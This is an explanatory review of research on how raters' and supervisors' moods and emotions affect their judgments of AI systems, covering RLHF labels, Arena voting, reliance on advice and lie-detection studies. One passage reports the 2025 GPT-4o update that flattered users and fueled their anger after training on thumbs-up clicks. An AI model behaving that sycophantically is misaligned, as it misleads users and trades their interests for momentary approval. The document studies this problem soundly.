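# How evaluators' emotional states affect human judgments of AI

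## What an evaluator's emotional state is, and where human judgments of AI are used

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge those systems. Paid raters compare chatbot answers, users click a thumb up or down, supervisors approve or refuse what an AI agent proposes to do, and testers try to provoke bad behavior before a release. All of these evaluators come to the task in some emotional state. Researchers study whether feelings such as anger, loneliness or attraction alter their judgments, and whether the change then affects AI systems trained on those judgments.

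Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about a dispute with a landlord. Answer A is warm but rather vague, while answer B is curt but gives the correct notice period. She picks B on a good day, but when she reads the same answers on a bad day, after an argument at home, she picks A. The database now holds two contradictory labels, with no record of why they differ.

People quite often fail to repeat their choices when they judge the same AI answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when they had first called one answer "much better", but only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about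 the same" rather than to the other answer. The researchers did not measure mood, so it could account for all of these changes or none.

Many of them would probably happen in any mood. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings when they rated the same items again after a short interval. People can revise a rating within minutes, too soon for most moods to change. Variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times is called occasion noise, and mood is only one possible source of it, along with tiredness and indecision. Some judgments are also steadier than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. On 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same score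 16 times for overall similarity and 19 times for similarity of meaning. It is probably easier to be consistent about how alike two texts are than about which one you like. The samples are small enough that any of these percentages could change by ten points or more in a new study.

### Moods, emotions and rater state

Affect is the general word for feelings. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, describe a mood as a mild and fairly stable feeling with no particular object, and an emotion as a more intense feeling about something specific. For example, general gloominess is a mood, while anger at someone is an emotion.

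Psychologists also distinguish feelings by their cause. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine a person eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity collector shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. The person's pity is called integral because it comes from the child, whom the decision is about. Their good mood is incidental because it comes from the weather and the ice cream, which have no bearing on the decision. People often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it. Here the answer mixes both feelings, so the person can mistake their good mood for a reaction to the appeal.

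Integral emotion is often useful. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, describes patients with damage to a part of the brain that joins emotion to thought. They feel less emotion and keep choosing risky gambles to the point of bankruptcy, even though they understand the odds. Integral emotion can also mislead, as when fear of flying leads someone to drive, which is more dangerous over the same distance. When a rater is irritated by an AI answer that talks down to the reader, the irritation is evidence about the answer, unlike irritation left over from a traffic jam. Integral and incidental emotion are harder to separate in a queue of tasks. Distress at a prompt about self-harm is integral to judging that prompt, but it becomes incidental if the rater still feels it two items later, while comparing recipes.

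The two reviews differ on which incidental feelings matter most. Lerner and colleagues write that incidental emotions carry over pervasively from one situation to the next, usually without the person noticing. Västfjäll and colleagues expect a strong emotion to affect unrelated judgments less than a mood does, because people who are furious generally know why and can discount the feeling. They see a greater risk later, when the anger has faded into a bad mood with no obvious source. However, they allow that an emotion such as anger may also bring a habit of interpretation, such as a readiness to blame, that persists even when the person knows what caused the emotion.

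*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses "rater state" to mean a rater's internal condition while rating, which includes affect, attention and self-control. This state changes from hour to hour, unlike the rater's politics, culture or native language, which researchers have studied far more as influences on labels.

### A hidden variable in the data

Preference data usually contains no direct measure of how raters felt, even if their feelings affected their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what an analyst typically has: the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a number identifying the rater. The rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing too. An analyst who finds the two contradictory labels in the landlord case therefore cannot tell whether the rater was having a bad day or the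 answers were close in quality. Without rater numbers, the analyst cannot even tell that one person gave both labels.

Raters disagree often enough that a modest effect of mood would be hard to see without measuring mood. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collects figures from earlier work in which pairs of raters agreed on 73–77% of comparisons between summaries and 63% of comparisons between chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It warns that these percentages are not directly comparable across studies. Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement.

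Asking raters afterward why they chose as they did would not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI answers. In 200 trials, the experimenters swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one and asked for a justification. Some participants missed the swap and defended the answer they had rejected. Because people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, their explanations are weak evidence of what influenced them, and a comment box would not reveal a rater's mood.

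Researchers have also shown little interest in how raters feel. Elangovan and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on language processing for titles containing "human" and "eval". Over 20 years, fewer than 7% of those papers used any term related to user experience in the title or abstract. This is a crude count, since a paper may discuss raters' feelings only in the main text.

### Where human judgment enters

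Developers use paid preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model replaces human raters for most of these answers, and it can only reproduce the patterns in the raters' labels, whatever caused those patterns.

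Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the mark to a choice between A and B before training. A hesitant preference then counts as much as a firm one, although people are least likely to repeat hesitant preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead excludes "slightly better" comparisons from its experiments.

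RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, so a rater's mood doesn't affect the reward. AI models also supply many of the preference labels that people used to give. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no one outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. He says it is still an open question in the field whether repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences.

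Users' votes can also be used in training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. People click these buttons while using the product, and they may be upset about the subject of their question. OpenAI gives no data on users' moods, so the episode shows only that training on momentary approval can make a model worse. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company overrode them because users in a trial liked the update, a decision it later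 called wrong. The testers' unease was integral affect, and it reflected a fault that the numerical tests had missed.

Public comparison sites such as Arena, the best known, collect votes from anyone. A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a statistical model for paired comparisons turns the votes into a ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the site ranks a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and that Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them. The voting data Arena releases to researchers contain prompts, outcomes and model pairings, but nothing about voters' emotional states. The top models' scores are close. In the week to November 22, 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings, put the first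 two at 1527 and 1520 points. On the Elo scale, a seven-point gap means that the leader would win about 51% of votes between them. Because the site hides the models' names and varies the pairings, a voter's bad mood doesn't consistently count against any particular model. Moods could affect the ranking only if they changed which style of answer people like and enough voters shared the same mood.

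Supervisors judge AI when they accept its advice or approve an agent's action, such as deleting files or sending a payment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude toward a system and reliance as the act of following its recommendations. A clerk may distrust a system but follow it anyway because the job leaves no alternative. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly, so a questionnaire about trust cannot measure it. Of the 22 experiments the paper reviews, 20 used novices, so the findings may not fully apply to professionals who approve an agent's actions all day.

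Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, decide what to try, when to give up, and whether a given response counts as a failure. A discouraged tester might stop early and report few faults even if the system has many.

### Leniency and discernment

A feeling could damage these judgments by making an evaluator more lenient or more severe toward all answers, or by making the evaluator worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures these two effects separately.

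Signal detection theory assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression of how flawed it is. Flawed answers give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions of flawed and sound answers overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups as the rater perceives them, so a rater with a d′ of zero cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how strong the impression has to be before the rater flags the answer. It is zero when the rater leans neither way and positive when the rater hesitates to flag. Both measures are calculated from H, the share of flawed answers flagged, and F, the share of sound answers flagged. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, giving d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

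Now give three raters the same 100 answers, 50 flawed and 50 sound.

| Rater | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 | 10 | 1.68 | 0 | 20 |
| Lenient | 30 | 5 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 25 |
| Less discerning | 30 | 20 | 0.51 | 0 | 40 |

The lenient rater and the less discerning rater both catch 30 flawed answers, down from the neutral rater's 40. A company that tested its raters only with planted faults would see the same drop in both cases and could not tell which problem it had. If it tracked only how many answers each rater flagged, it would notice the lenient rater, who flags 35, but miss the less discerning one, who flags 50, as the neutral rater does.

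The two raters also need different remedies. If the lenient rater lowered their threshold to the neutral level with the same sensitivity, they would flag about 39 flawed answers and 11 sound ones, nearly the neutral result. No change of threshold would do that for the less discerning rater, who has lost information about the answers. The difference between d′ values of 1.68 and 1.53 could easily be due to chance, since each has a standard error of about 0.3 with 50 answers of each kind. The fall to 0.51 is harder to attribute to chance.

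Leniency matters most when people judge one thing at a time, as with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, approvals, and a red-teamer's verdict on a response. It largely cancels out when they choose between two answers, because a rater who thinks better of both by the same amount still prefers the same one. The rater in the landlord case either paid less attention to the notice period or, on a bad day, wanted warmth more than accuracy, and neither of these is leniency. Both would look like a loss of discernment if her ratings were scored against a fixed standard of accuracy, although the second is a change in what she values.

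An experiment can therefore find that angry or lonely people rate an AI lower or higher without showing that they judge it less accurately. For each feeling, researchers need to determine whether it changes leniency, changes discernment, or has no measured effect.

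## Laboratory experiments on emotion and judgments of people, claims and work

In most experiments on feelings and judgment, participants judge other people, statements or teachers. They usually write about an upsetting memory or watch a film clip, then begin what looks like a separate study and judge something unrelated to the memory or film. Researchers assign the films at random, so if a large angry group judges more harshly than a large cheerful one, the film is the likely reason. Psychologists have used this method to study anger, gratitude, sadness and sexual arousal, and some have used it to study trust in machines. Applying results about judgments of people, claims or courses to people who rate AI requires an inference.

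### How a feeling could enter a rating

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in the 1980s that people use their mood as information, and so can mistake it for a reaction to whatever they are judging. In their best-known study, summarized in Dunn and Schweitzer's *Feeling and Believing* (2005), people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers first drew people's attention to the weather. If raters work the same way, a rater in a bad mood will give fewer thumbs up to good and bad answers alike, and will stop doing so once she remembers why she feels bad. The effect would mostly cancel out when she compares two answers, because she would be less lenient toward both.

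In Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, mood has little influence on a judgment when people recall an opinion they already hold or look for reasons to support a conclusion they want to reach. It has more influence when they go by a quick impression or build a new opinion from many details. On this account, a bad mood should hardly affect a rater checking whether an answer names the right capital of Australia, but it could affect one deciding which of two condolence letters is more comforting.

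Thinking harder would not necessarily stop an evaluator's mood from affecting her judgment. Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* describes experiments in which people explained conflicts with their partners. Those in a bad mood were more likely to blame lasting, general causes, and the effect was stronger for serious conflicts, which took people longer to think through.

Forgas also thinks that mood changes how closely people pay attention. In his view, mild gloom warns people of possible problems, so they attend to details, while cheerfulness suggests that all is well, so they rely more on first impressions and what they already believe. *Affective Ingredients*, an overview of this research, gives a similar account of happy moods. A gloomy rater should therefore be more discerning and catch more errors.

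Hunsinger, Isbell and Clore expect nearly the reverse in some settings. *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception* (Park and Daibo, 2014) describes their hypothesis that a good mood encourages whatever way of thinking is dominant at the time and a bad mood discourages it. On this view, a rater trained to verify every claim should check more thoroughly when she is cheerful, because careful checking is her dominant way of thinking. Park and Daibo raise the same worry about police interviews, where detectives are supposed to be systematic from the start.

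Both theories deal mainly with good and bad moods. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's appraisal-tendency account distinguishes between emotions that are equally unpleasant. An angry person typically feels sure about what happened and holds someone else responsible, while a frightened person feels uncertain and not in control. In a 2001 study, Lerner and Keltner found that angry people judged risks more optimistically than frightened people did. If an AI agent asked for permission to delete a folder, a frightened supervisor should therefore be more likely to refuse, and an angry one more likely to think that nothing would go wrong. But Dunn and Schweitzer found that anger also makes people less willing to trust others, so the angry supervisor might see less danger in the deletion but also trust the agent less. The theory does not predict which effect would determine the supervisor's decision.

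### Trust in other people

Dunn and Schweitzer recruited 120 people at a large train station and had them write about something that had made them very angry, sad or happy. Typical topics were a neighbor's destructive behavior, a death and the birth of a child. The participants then rated a coworker or acquaintance on ten seven-point questions, such as how likely that person was to repay a $40 loan. None of the written accounts clearly involved the person being rated. Ratings averaged 5.78 among happy participants, 5.06 among sad participants and 4.05 among angry participants.

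Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so unpleasantness alone can't explain why angry people were a point less trusting than sad people. Dunn and Schweitzer think an emotion's effect on trust depends on whom the emotion is about. People are usually angry at or grateful to someone else, while pride and guilt are about oneself. In an experiment with 161 people, the average trust rating was 5.74 after writing about gratitude and 4.47 after writing about anger. It was 5.12 after pride and 5.07 after guilt, although pride is pleasant and guilt is not.

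Emotions affected trust only when people felt them, and being reminded of one was not enough. In another experiment at the station, some of the 64 participants only thought of a time when they had been very angry or very grateful, and said whether it had come to mind at once. Trust ratings did not differ between those who thought of anger and those who thought of gratitude, but they did differ among people who wrote about such a time.

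Anger stopped affecting trust when people were prompted to connect it with its source. Students watched an interview with another student, and later saw either a comedy routine or a film scene in which teenagers harass an Amish man, followed by a story about similar attacks. The amused students rated their trust in the interviewee at 5.44 on average, and the angry ones at 4.87. Other students saw the same material, followed by a ten-second message saying that even short film clips can influence people's emotions. Among them, the average was 5.39 for the amused students and 5.33 for the angry ones. The angry students who saw the message were still about as angry as those who had not, so they had apparently stopped counting their anger against the interviewee. Naming the source of a feeling is therefore an obvious remedy to try with raters.

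Anger also had no measurable effect on trust in people whom the participants knew well. In the last experiment, 175 students rated their trust in a fellow student after writing about an emotional event or, in the neutral group, about a classroom. Among students who barely knew the person they rated, the angry group gave 4.45, the neutral group 5.06 and the grateful group 5.77. The three groups did not differ significantly when they knew the person well. Ratings of friends were high in all groups, which left less room for a difference, though the angry and grateful students' ratings had almost the same distribution. This was the only one of the five experiments with a neutral group, so only it shows both that anger lowers trust and that gratitude raises it.

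Forgas reports a different result for couples. In one field study and one laboratory study, people in a good mood evaluated their relationships more favorably than people in a bad mood, however long they had been together. His theory is consistent with both findings, because people may recall a settled opinion of a friend but think again about a relationship each time they judge it. Because the theory allows either result, it is hard to predict from it how mood will affect judgments of an AI system. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year might rate it from habit, or might reconsider it with each new answer.

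Dunn and Schweitzer did not know whether the people being rated were trustworthy, so their results show that emotion makes raters more or less generous, but not whether it makes them worse at telling whom to trust. It is also unclear whether evaluators see an AI system as someone to be angry at. If anger carries over because people hold someone else responsible, it should affect evaluators who think a chatbot has intentions more than those who treat it like a calculator.

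### Taking advice

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) measured reliance on advice by how far people revised their estimates. Participants first estimated the weight of three people from photographs. They then watched a man being treated unfairly, a man receiving an unexpected favor from his coworkers, or fish at the Great Barrier Reef. Finally, they saw the photographs again, with estimates supposedly from another participant, and gave new estimates.

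The researchers calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If someone first guesses 180 pounds, sees advice of 166 and settles on 173, they have moved 7 of the 14 pounds toward the advice, so its weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. When two people are equally well informed, the sensible weight is 0.5, because averaging their guesses tends to cancel out some of their errors. People usually give advice less weight than that.

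In the first experiment, with 109 students, the average weight given to advice was 0.17 in the angry group, 0.27 in the neutral group and 0.55 in the grateful group. A second experiment, with 107 people, produced almost the same averages, at 0.18, 0.26 and 0.52. Its participants also rated how much they trusted the adviser, about whom they knew almost nothing. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.39 in the angry group, 2.84 in the neutral group and 4.67 in the grateful group. These differences in trust statistically accounted for most of the difference in how much advice people took.

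The grateful participants also ended up more accurate. The groups' first estimates were off by 22 to 24 pounds on average. In the first experiment, the final estimates were off by 19.4 pounds in the angry group, 17.3 in the neutral group and 13.6 in the grateful group. The harm from anger is much less clear than the benefit from gratitude. Angry participants in that experiment improved by 4.7 pounds and neutral ones by 4.5, but in the second experiment the angry group improved by 3.5 pounds and the neutral group by 5.5.

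Gratitude improved participants' estimates by making them more likely to follow advice, not by making them better at judging weight. Gino and Schweitzer had set the advice within 2 to 10 pounds of the true weight, much closer than most participants got on their own, so almost any reason for following it would have helped. They point this out, and they expect gratitude to harm accuracy when the advice is bad and people's own estimates are good.

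The effect of bad advice is easy to work out. If *w* is the weight given to the advice, and errors count as positive when too high and negative when too low, then:

final error = (1 − *w*) × own error + *w* × adviser's error

The table applies the advice weights from the first experiment to an example in which a person weighs 160 pounds and a participant first guesses 180. The good advice is 166 pounds and the bad advice is 210.

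| Feeling | Weight of advice | Final error, advice of 166 | Final error, advice of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 17.6 | 25.1 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 12.3 | 36.5 |

The grateful participant does best when the advice is good, and the angry one does best when it is bad. Advice that errs in the opposite direction from the participant's own estimate is an exception. If the adviser had guessed 130, which is further from the truth than 180, all three participants would still have ended up closer to the truth than they began, because the two errors partly cancel.

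Many decisions about AI advice require people to accept or reject an answer, so they cannot average it with their own. Imagine a clerk who is right 60 times in 100 on her own and uses a system that is right 80 times in 100. If she adopts its answer in 17% of cases and cannot tell when it is wrong, she will be right about 63 times in 100 and will adopt about 3 of its 20 mistakes. If gratitude leads her to adopt it in 55% of cases, she will be right 71 times but will adopt 11 mistakes. She would be more accurate overall but worse at catching the system's errors. Every participant in Gino and Schweitzer's experiments received good advice, so the results cannot show whether anger or gratitude changes people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

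These figures also call for caution because Francesca Gino faced accusations of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that a judge ruled for Harvard in November 2026 on all eight claims in her lawsuit. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that she has since asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim.

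Schweitzer and five other researchers who had written papers with Gino set up Many Co-Authors, a website on the origin of the data in those papers. Its page on the two advice experiments contains no accusation against the experiments. However, Schweitzer states there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. Other researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out whether the effect is real.

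### Detecting lies and false claims

A statement is either a lie or not, so experiments on lie detection can measure discernment as well as suspicion. Park and Daibo cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which people without special training judged 54% of statements correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Forgas and East (2008), in *On being happy and gullible*, found that people in a bad mood were more skeptical and better at detecting deception. Participants watched a film that put them in a good, neutral or bad mood, then saw videos of people denying a theft. Half were lying, and all could win movie tickets by being convincing. According to Forgas, only participants in a bad mood detected the liars more often than chance.

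Forgas says that the gloomy participants were better at distinguishing the innocent from the guilty, but most of the advantage he describes is in catching the guilty. People who were merely more suspicious would also catch more liars, so evidence of better discernment has to include how they judge honest speakers.

Reinhard and Schwarz (2012), in *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*, tested one reason why sadness might improve discernment. People commonly believe that liars avoid eye contact or fidget, although what a speaker says is a better guide. The researchers expected sad people to attend more to content and happy people to rely more on the speaker's manner, which would make sad people more accurate about both true and false messages. Park and Daibo cite this work and that of Forgas and East as evidence that sadness improves accuracy.

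Park and Daibo then compared sadness with anger. They asked Japanese students to write for ten minutes about a recent event that had made them angry or sad, or about what they had done that morning, and then to judge four video interviews, two honest and two dishonest. Among the 47 students in the analysis, the sad group judged 65.6% correctly, the neutral group 46.8% and the angry group 38.3%. Only the difference between the sad and angry groups was statistically significant, and the angry group was not reliably worse than chance. The sad group's advantage was similar for honest and dishonest interviews, which suggests that sad students were better at telling them apart, not just more suspicious. However, each student judged only four interviews, averaging about 2.6 correct answers in the sad group and 1.5 in the angry group, and different speakers might have produced a different result.

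The angry students also reported relying more on how the speakers behaved, and the sad students more on what the speakers said. In a Korean follow-up, Park (2015) traced the difference to certainty. Angry people felt surer of their judgments and so had less reason to examine the evidence, which sad people examined more carefully. This fits Lerner and Keltner's account, because the two groups differed in accuracy even though both had written about something unpleasant.

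Bad moods can also make people less susceptible to superficial signs of truth. Forgas describes an experiment in which participants judged 30 obscure claims, half of them true. One was that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood instead of iron. People generally found a claim more believable when it was printed in high contrast, which made it easier to read, but participants in a bad mood did not show this bias. If the result extends to the clear headings and confident, fluent prose that AI answers often have, a rater in a bad mood might be less impressed by them. However, the experimenters changed only the legibility of the text, not the quality of the writing.

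The clearest statistical evidence that bad moods improve discernment comes from a study of memory. Researchers staged a scene in which a woman burst into a lecture and argued with the lecturer in front of students. A week later, they put the students in a good or bad mood and asked them questions containing false details, such as a brown coat that the intruder hadn't worn. Students in a bad mood were much less likely to absorb the false details into their memories, and a signal detection analysis showed that they were better at telling correct details from false ones.

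Leniency can explain other results that look like gullibility. Forgas and his colleagues asked people to rate meaningless sentences randomly assembled from New Age phrases or psychological jargon. Those in a good mood saw more meaning in the sentences and were more trusting. Because all the sentences were meaningless, the higher ratings could just reflect leniency, but Forgas reports that a separate analysis also found poorer discrimination in the good-mood group. The more trusting participants were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.23, so a rater's confidence would be little help in spotting the problem.

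*Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?*, a review by Forgas, limits the benefit of bad moods to situations that require close attention to the material. Rating an AI answer for accuracy requires such attention. But if sad people do better because they ignore a speaker's face and gestures, they may have little advantage with text, which has neither. A chatbot's tone might influence readers as a face and gestures do, but this needs testing. Forgas is also reviewing tests of his own theory, and much of the evidence comes from him and his collaborators.

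### Rating teaching

Course evaluations are closer to the work of AI raters than lie detection is. Students score teaching on criteria such as clarity or helpfulness, usually without a correct answer to check against. In *Influences of Mood on Academic Course Evaluations*, Zumbach and Funke (2014) tried to put students in a better or worse mood by changing their facial expressions while they filled in evaluation forms during lectures. The students in the better mood rated several aspects of the teaching more highly. All of the students had attended the same kind of lecture, so differences in teaching do not explain the result.

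*Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching* describes an experiment in which some groups of students received chocolate cookies during a session and evaluated the teaching more favorably than the other groups. The cookies had nothing to do with the course content, but they may have put students in a good mood or made them grateful to the teacher who brought them. If gratitude was the cause, a comparable case for AI would be a user who rates a chatbot leniently because it was free or had helped her the day before.

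Mood may change how people judge teaching without changing what they notice about it. For her master's thesis, *The Effects of Mood on Performance Evaluation*, Frizell (1993) put people in a happy or sad mood, showed them a 15-minute video of a teacher, and asked them to evaluate the teacher's performance. She found some support for the idea that mood influenced the evaluations. But the happy and sad groups did not differ measurably in how well they remembered what the teacher had done, or in how readily they said they remembered something.

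Good moods may simply raise all marks. To find out whether they also affect comparisons, an experimenter would have to show students a better and a worse lecture and see whether mood changed the difference between the marks they gave the two.

### How well the findings have held up

Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect that led to the idea of mood as information. Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, ran nine tests of whether a passing mood changes people's ratings of their lives and found small, inconsistent effects. Ratings of life satisfaction may be unusually resistant to mood, since most people have thought about their lives before and, on Forgas's account, can recall an opinion instead of forming one. A rater seeing an AI answer for the first time has no such opinion to recall. Even so, these results weaken the case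 for expecting mood to have large effects on ratings in general.

The method behind the course evaluation experiment is also disputed. Facial feedback, the idea that a facial expression can change a person's feelings, became famous through a 1988 study. Participants found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, than when they held it with their lips. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the study in 17 laboratories and did not find the effect. In *A Multi-Lab Test of the Facial Feedback Hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration*, Coles and colleagues (2022) found that people felt somewhat happier when they deliberately copied a smile, but the results for the pen were inconclusive. Posed expressions can therefore probably change mood a little, depending on the method, but this is a weak basis for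 assuming that mood explains the change in Zumbach and Funke's course ratings.

Some of the original effects are also surprisingly large. In Dunn and Schweitzer's first experiment, happy and angry people differed in trust by about two standard deviations, roughly the average difference in height between men and women. It would be remarkable for a writing exercise to have an effect that large. When students judged the same stranger after watching films, the difference was about 0.7 standard deviations. The two experiments differed in several ways, but the one with the smaller effect was more controlled. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate effects, because a modest difference in a small group often fails to reach statistical significance and journals are less likely to publish it.

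Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026), in *Age, anger, and gratitude*, asked 132 adults of different ages, online, to recall an emotional or neutral event, and then gave them a task in which they could take advice. The recall exercise did not produce the intended emotions, so the experiment could not show whether anger or gratitude changes how much advice people take, and it does not count against Gino and Schweitzer's result. The failure shows that a method that worked at a train station may not work over the internet, where many AI raters do their jobs.

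Leon and colleagues then looked at how positive people felt overall. People in a better mood took no more advice than others, although a study of this size could easily miss a weak connection. People in a better mood did think the advice was more accurate, and people who thought so tended to take more of it. A good mood may have improved people's opinion of the advice without changing their behavior much, or people may have felt better because they believed the task was going well.

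## Experiments that induce an emotion and then measure trust in a machine

Researchers have also changed people's feelings before asking them to work with a machine. The machines include an aid for reading X-rays, talking robots in a driving simulator, a fake smart speaker and customer service chatbots. All were scripted, fictitious or much simpler than a current language model. These experiments are closer to judging AI than experiments on trust in a stranger, but most measure how much people trusted the machine or how often they followed its advice, not whether they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

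### Mood and an X-ray screening aid

The clearest evidence that mood affects trust in a machine comes from *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011). Merritt showed people video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with help from an automated system invented for the experiment. At five points in the task, she measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system. She also asked how accurate they thought the system was and how accurate they were themselves. Her analysis accounted for their current feelings and their propensity to trust machines, meaning their general readiness to trust any machine.

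Happiness increased both trust in the system and liking for it throughout the task. Early in the task, only liking predicted greater reliance on the system. Later, trust predicted reliance. Beliefs about the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point, though they may have affected it indirectly by changing how much people trusted the system.

Merritt based her predictions on Forgas's affect infusion model, in which mood matters most when people have to form a new opinion. Her participants had never seen the system before, so at the start they had little to judge it by except how they felt about it.

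She argues that happiness made people like the system, and liking it made them rely on it. The film clips are good evidence for the first step because she controlled who saw which clip, but the evidence for the second is weaker because she could not control who liked the system. If the first few images happened to go well for some participants, that might have made them like the system more and rely on it more.

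Another X-ray study also found that liking mattered only early on. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants received advice simultaneously from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation better than the person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trust was related to which adviser they followed. If feelings about a machine matter most before people have experience with it, they should affect the judgments of an Arena voter, who meets two anonymous models each time, more than those of a supervisor who has worked with the same agent for months.

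Merritt suggests that liking a new system may be key to relying on it appropriately, and that designers could increase liking by putting people in a good mood. As with gratitude in Gino and Schweitzer's experiments, a good mood would help only when the advice is good.

Fifteen years later, Merritt supervised a dissertation that used a similar task, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026). Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear in participants working with an X-ray screening aid, and succeeded with some of these emotions. The emotions had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it, but participants' propensity to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

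The results may differ because Shirase's experiment was too small to detect an effect. The dissertation's abstract gives neither the sample size nor the statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Power falls quickly when researchers divide participants among several emotions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, they need about 100 people in each, or 500 for five emotions. With 30 people in each group, the chance is about one in three.

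The two experiments may also have tested different things. Merritt's positive result is about happiness, so Shirase's result contradicts it only if Shirase's procedure induced happiness. Merritt also included people's measured feelings in her model, and people who say they are happy may rate everything higher, including a machine, whatever film they have just watched.

People may also have changed between 2011 and 2026. Someone who has used automated advice for years probably has a settled opinion of it, which on Forgas's account leaves less room for mood to affect their judgment. Shirase's finding about propensity to trust fits this idea, but the experiments may differ in too many other ways to test it. The most likely explanation is that mood has at most a modest effect on trust in this kind of aid, and a single experiment can easily overestimate or miss it.

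### A driving simulator and the problem of many tests

Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, tested 48 young drivers, all college students. For 12 minutes, 16 wrote about a happy experience, 16 about one that had made them angry, and 16 about their previous day. They then drove a simulated car that steered itself but sometimes asked them to take over.

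Each student drove twice, each time with a different small humanoid robot beside them announcing what lay ahead. One robot was always right, and the other got one detail in three wrong, for example by saying an obstacle was three miles ahead when it was about a quarter of a mile away. After each drive, the students filled in questionnaires that included three trust scales.

The emotion groups did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. On the general trust-in-automation scale, usually scored from 1 to 7, angry students averaged 4.97, neutral students 4.75 and happy students 4.61. If anger lowers trust in machines as it does in acquaintances, happy students should have scored highest and angry students lowest.

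The claim in the paper's title is based on two individual questions from the affective trust scale, which covers emotional bonds. Angry students were less likely than the others to say they would feel a loss if they could no longer use the robot. They averaged 1.29, against 2.40 for neutral students and 2.47 for happy ones (*p* = 0.025). On the other question, happy students who had driven with the reliable robot were more likely to say that they and the robot had invested emotionally in working together. The effect of emotion on this answer depended on the robot's reliability (*p* = 0.029).

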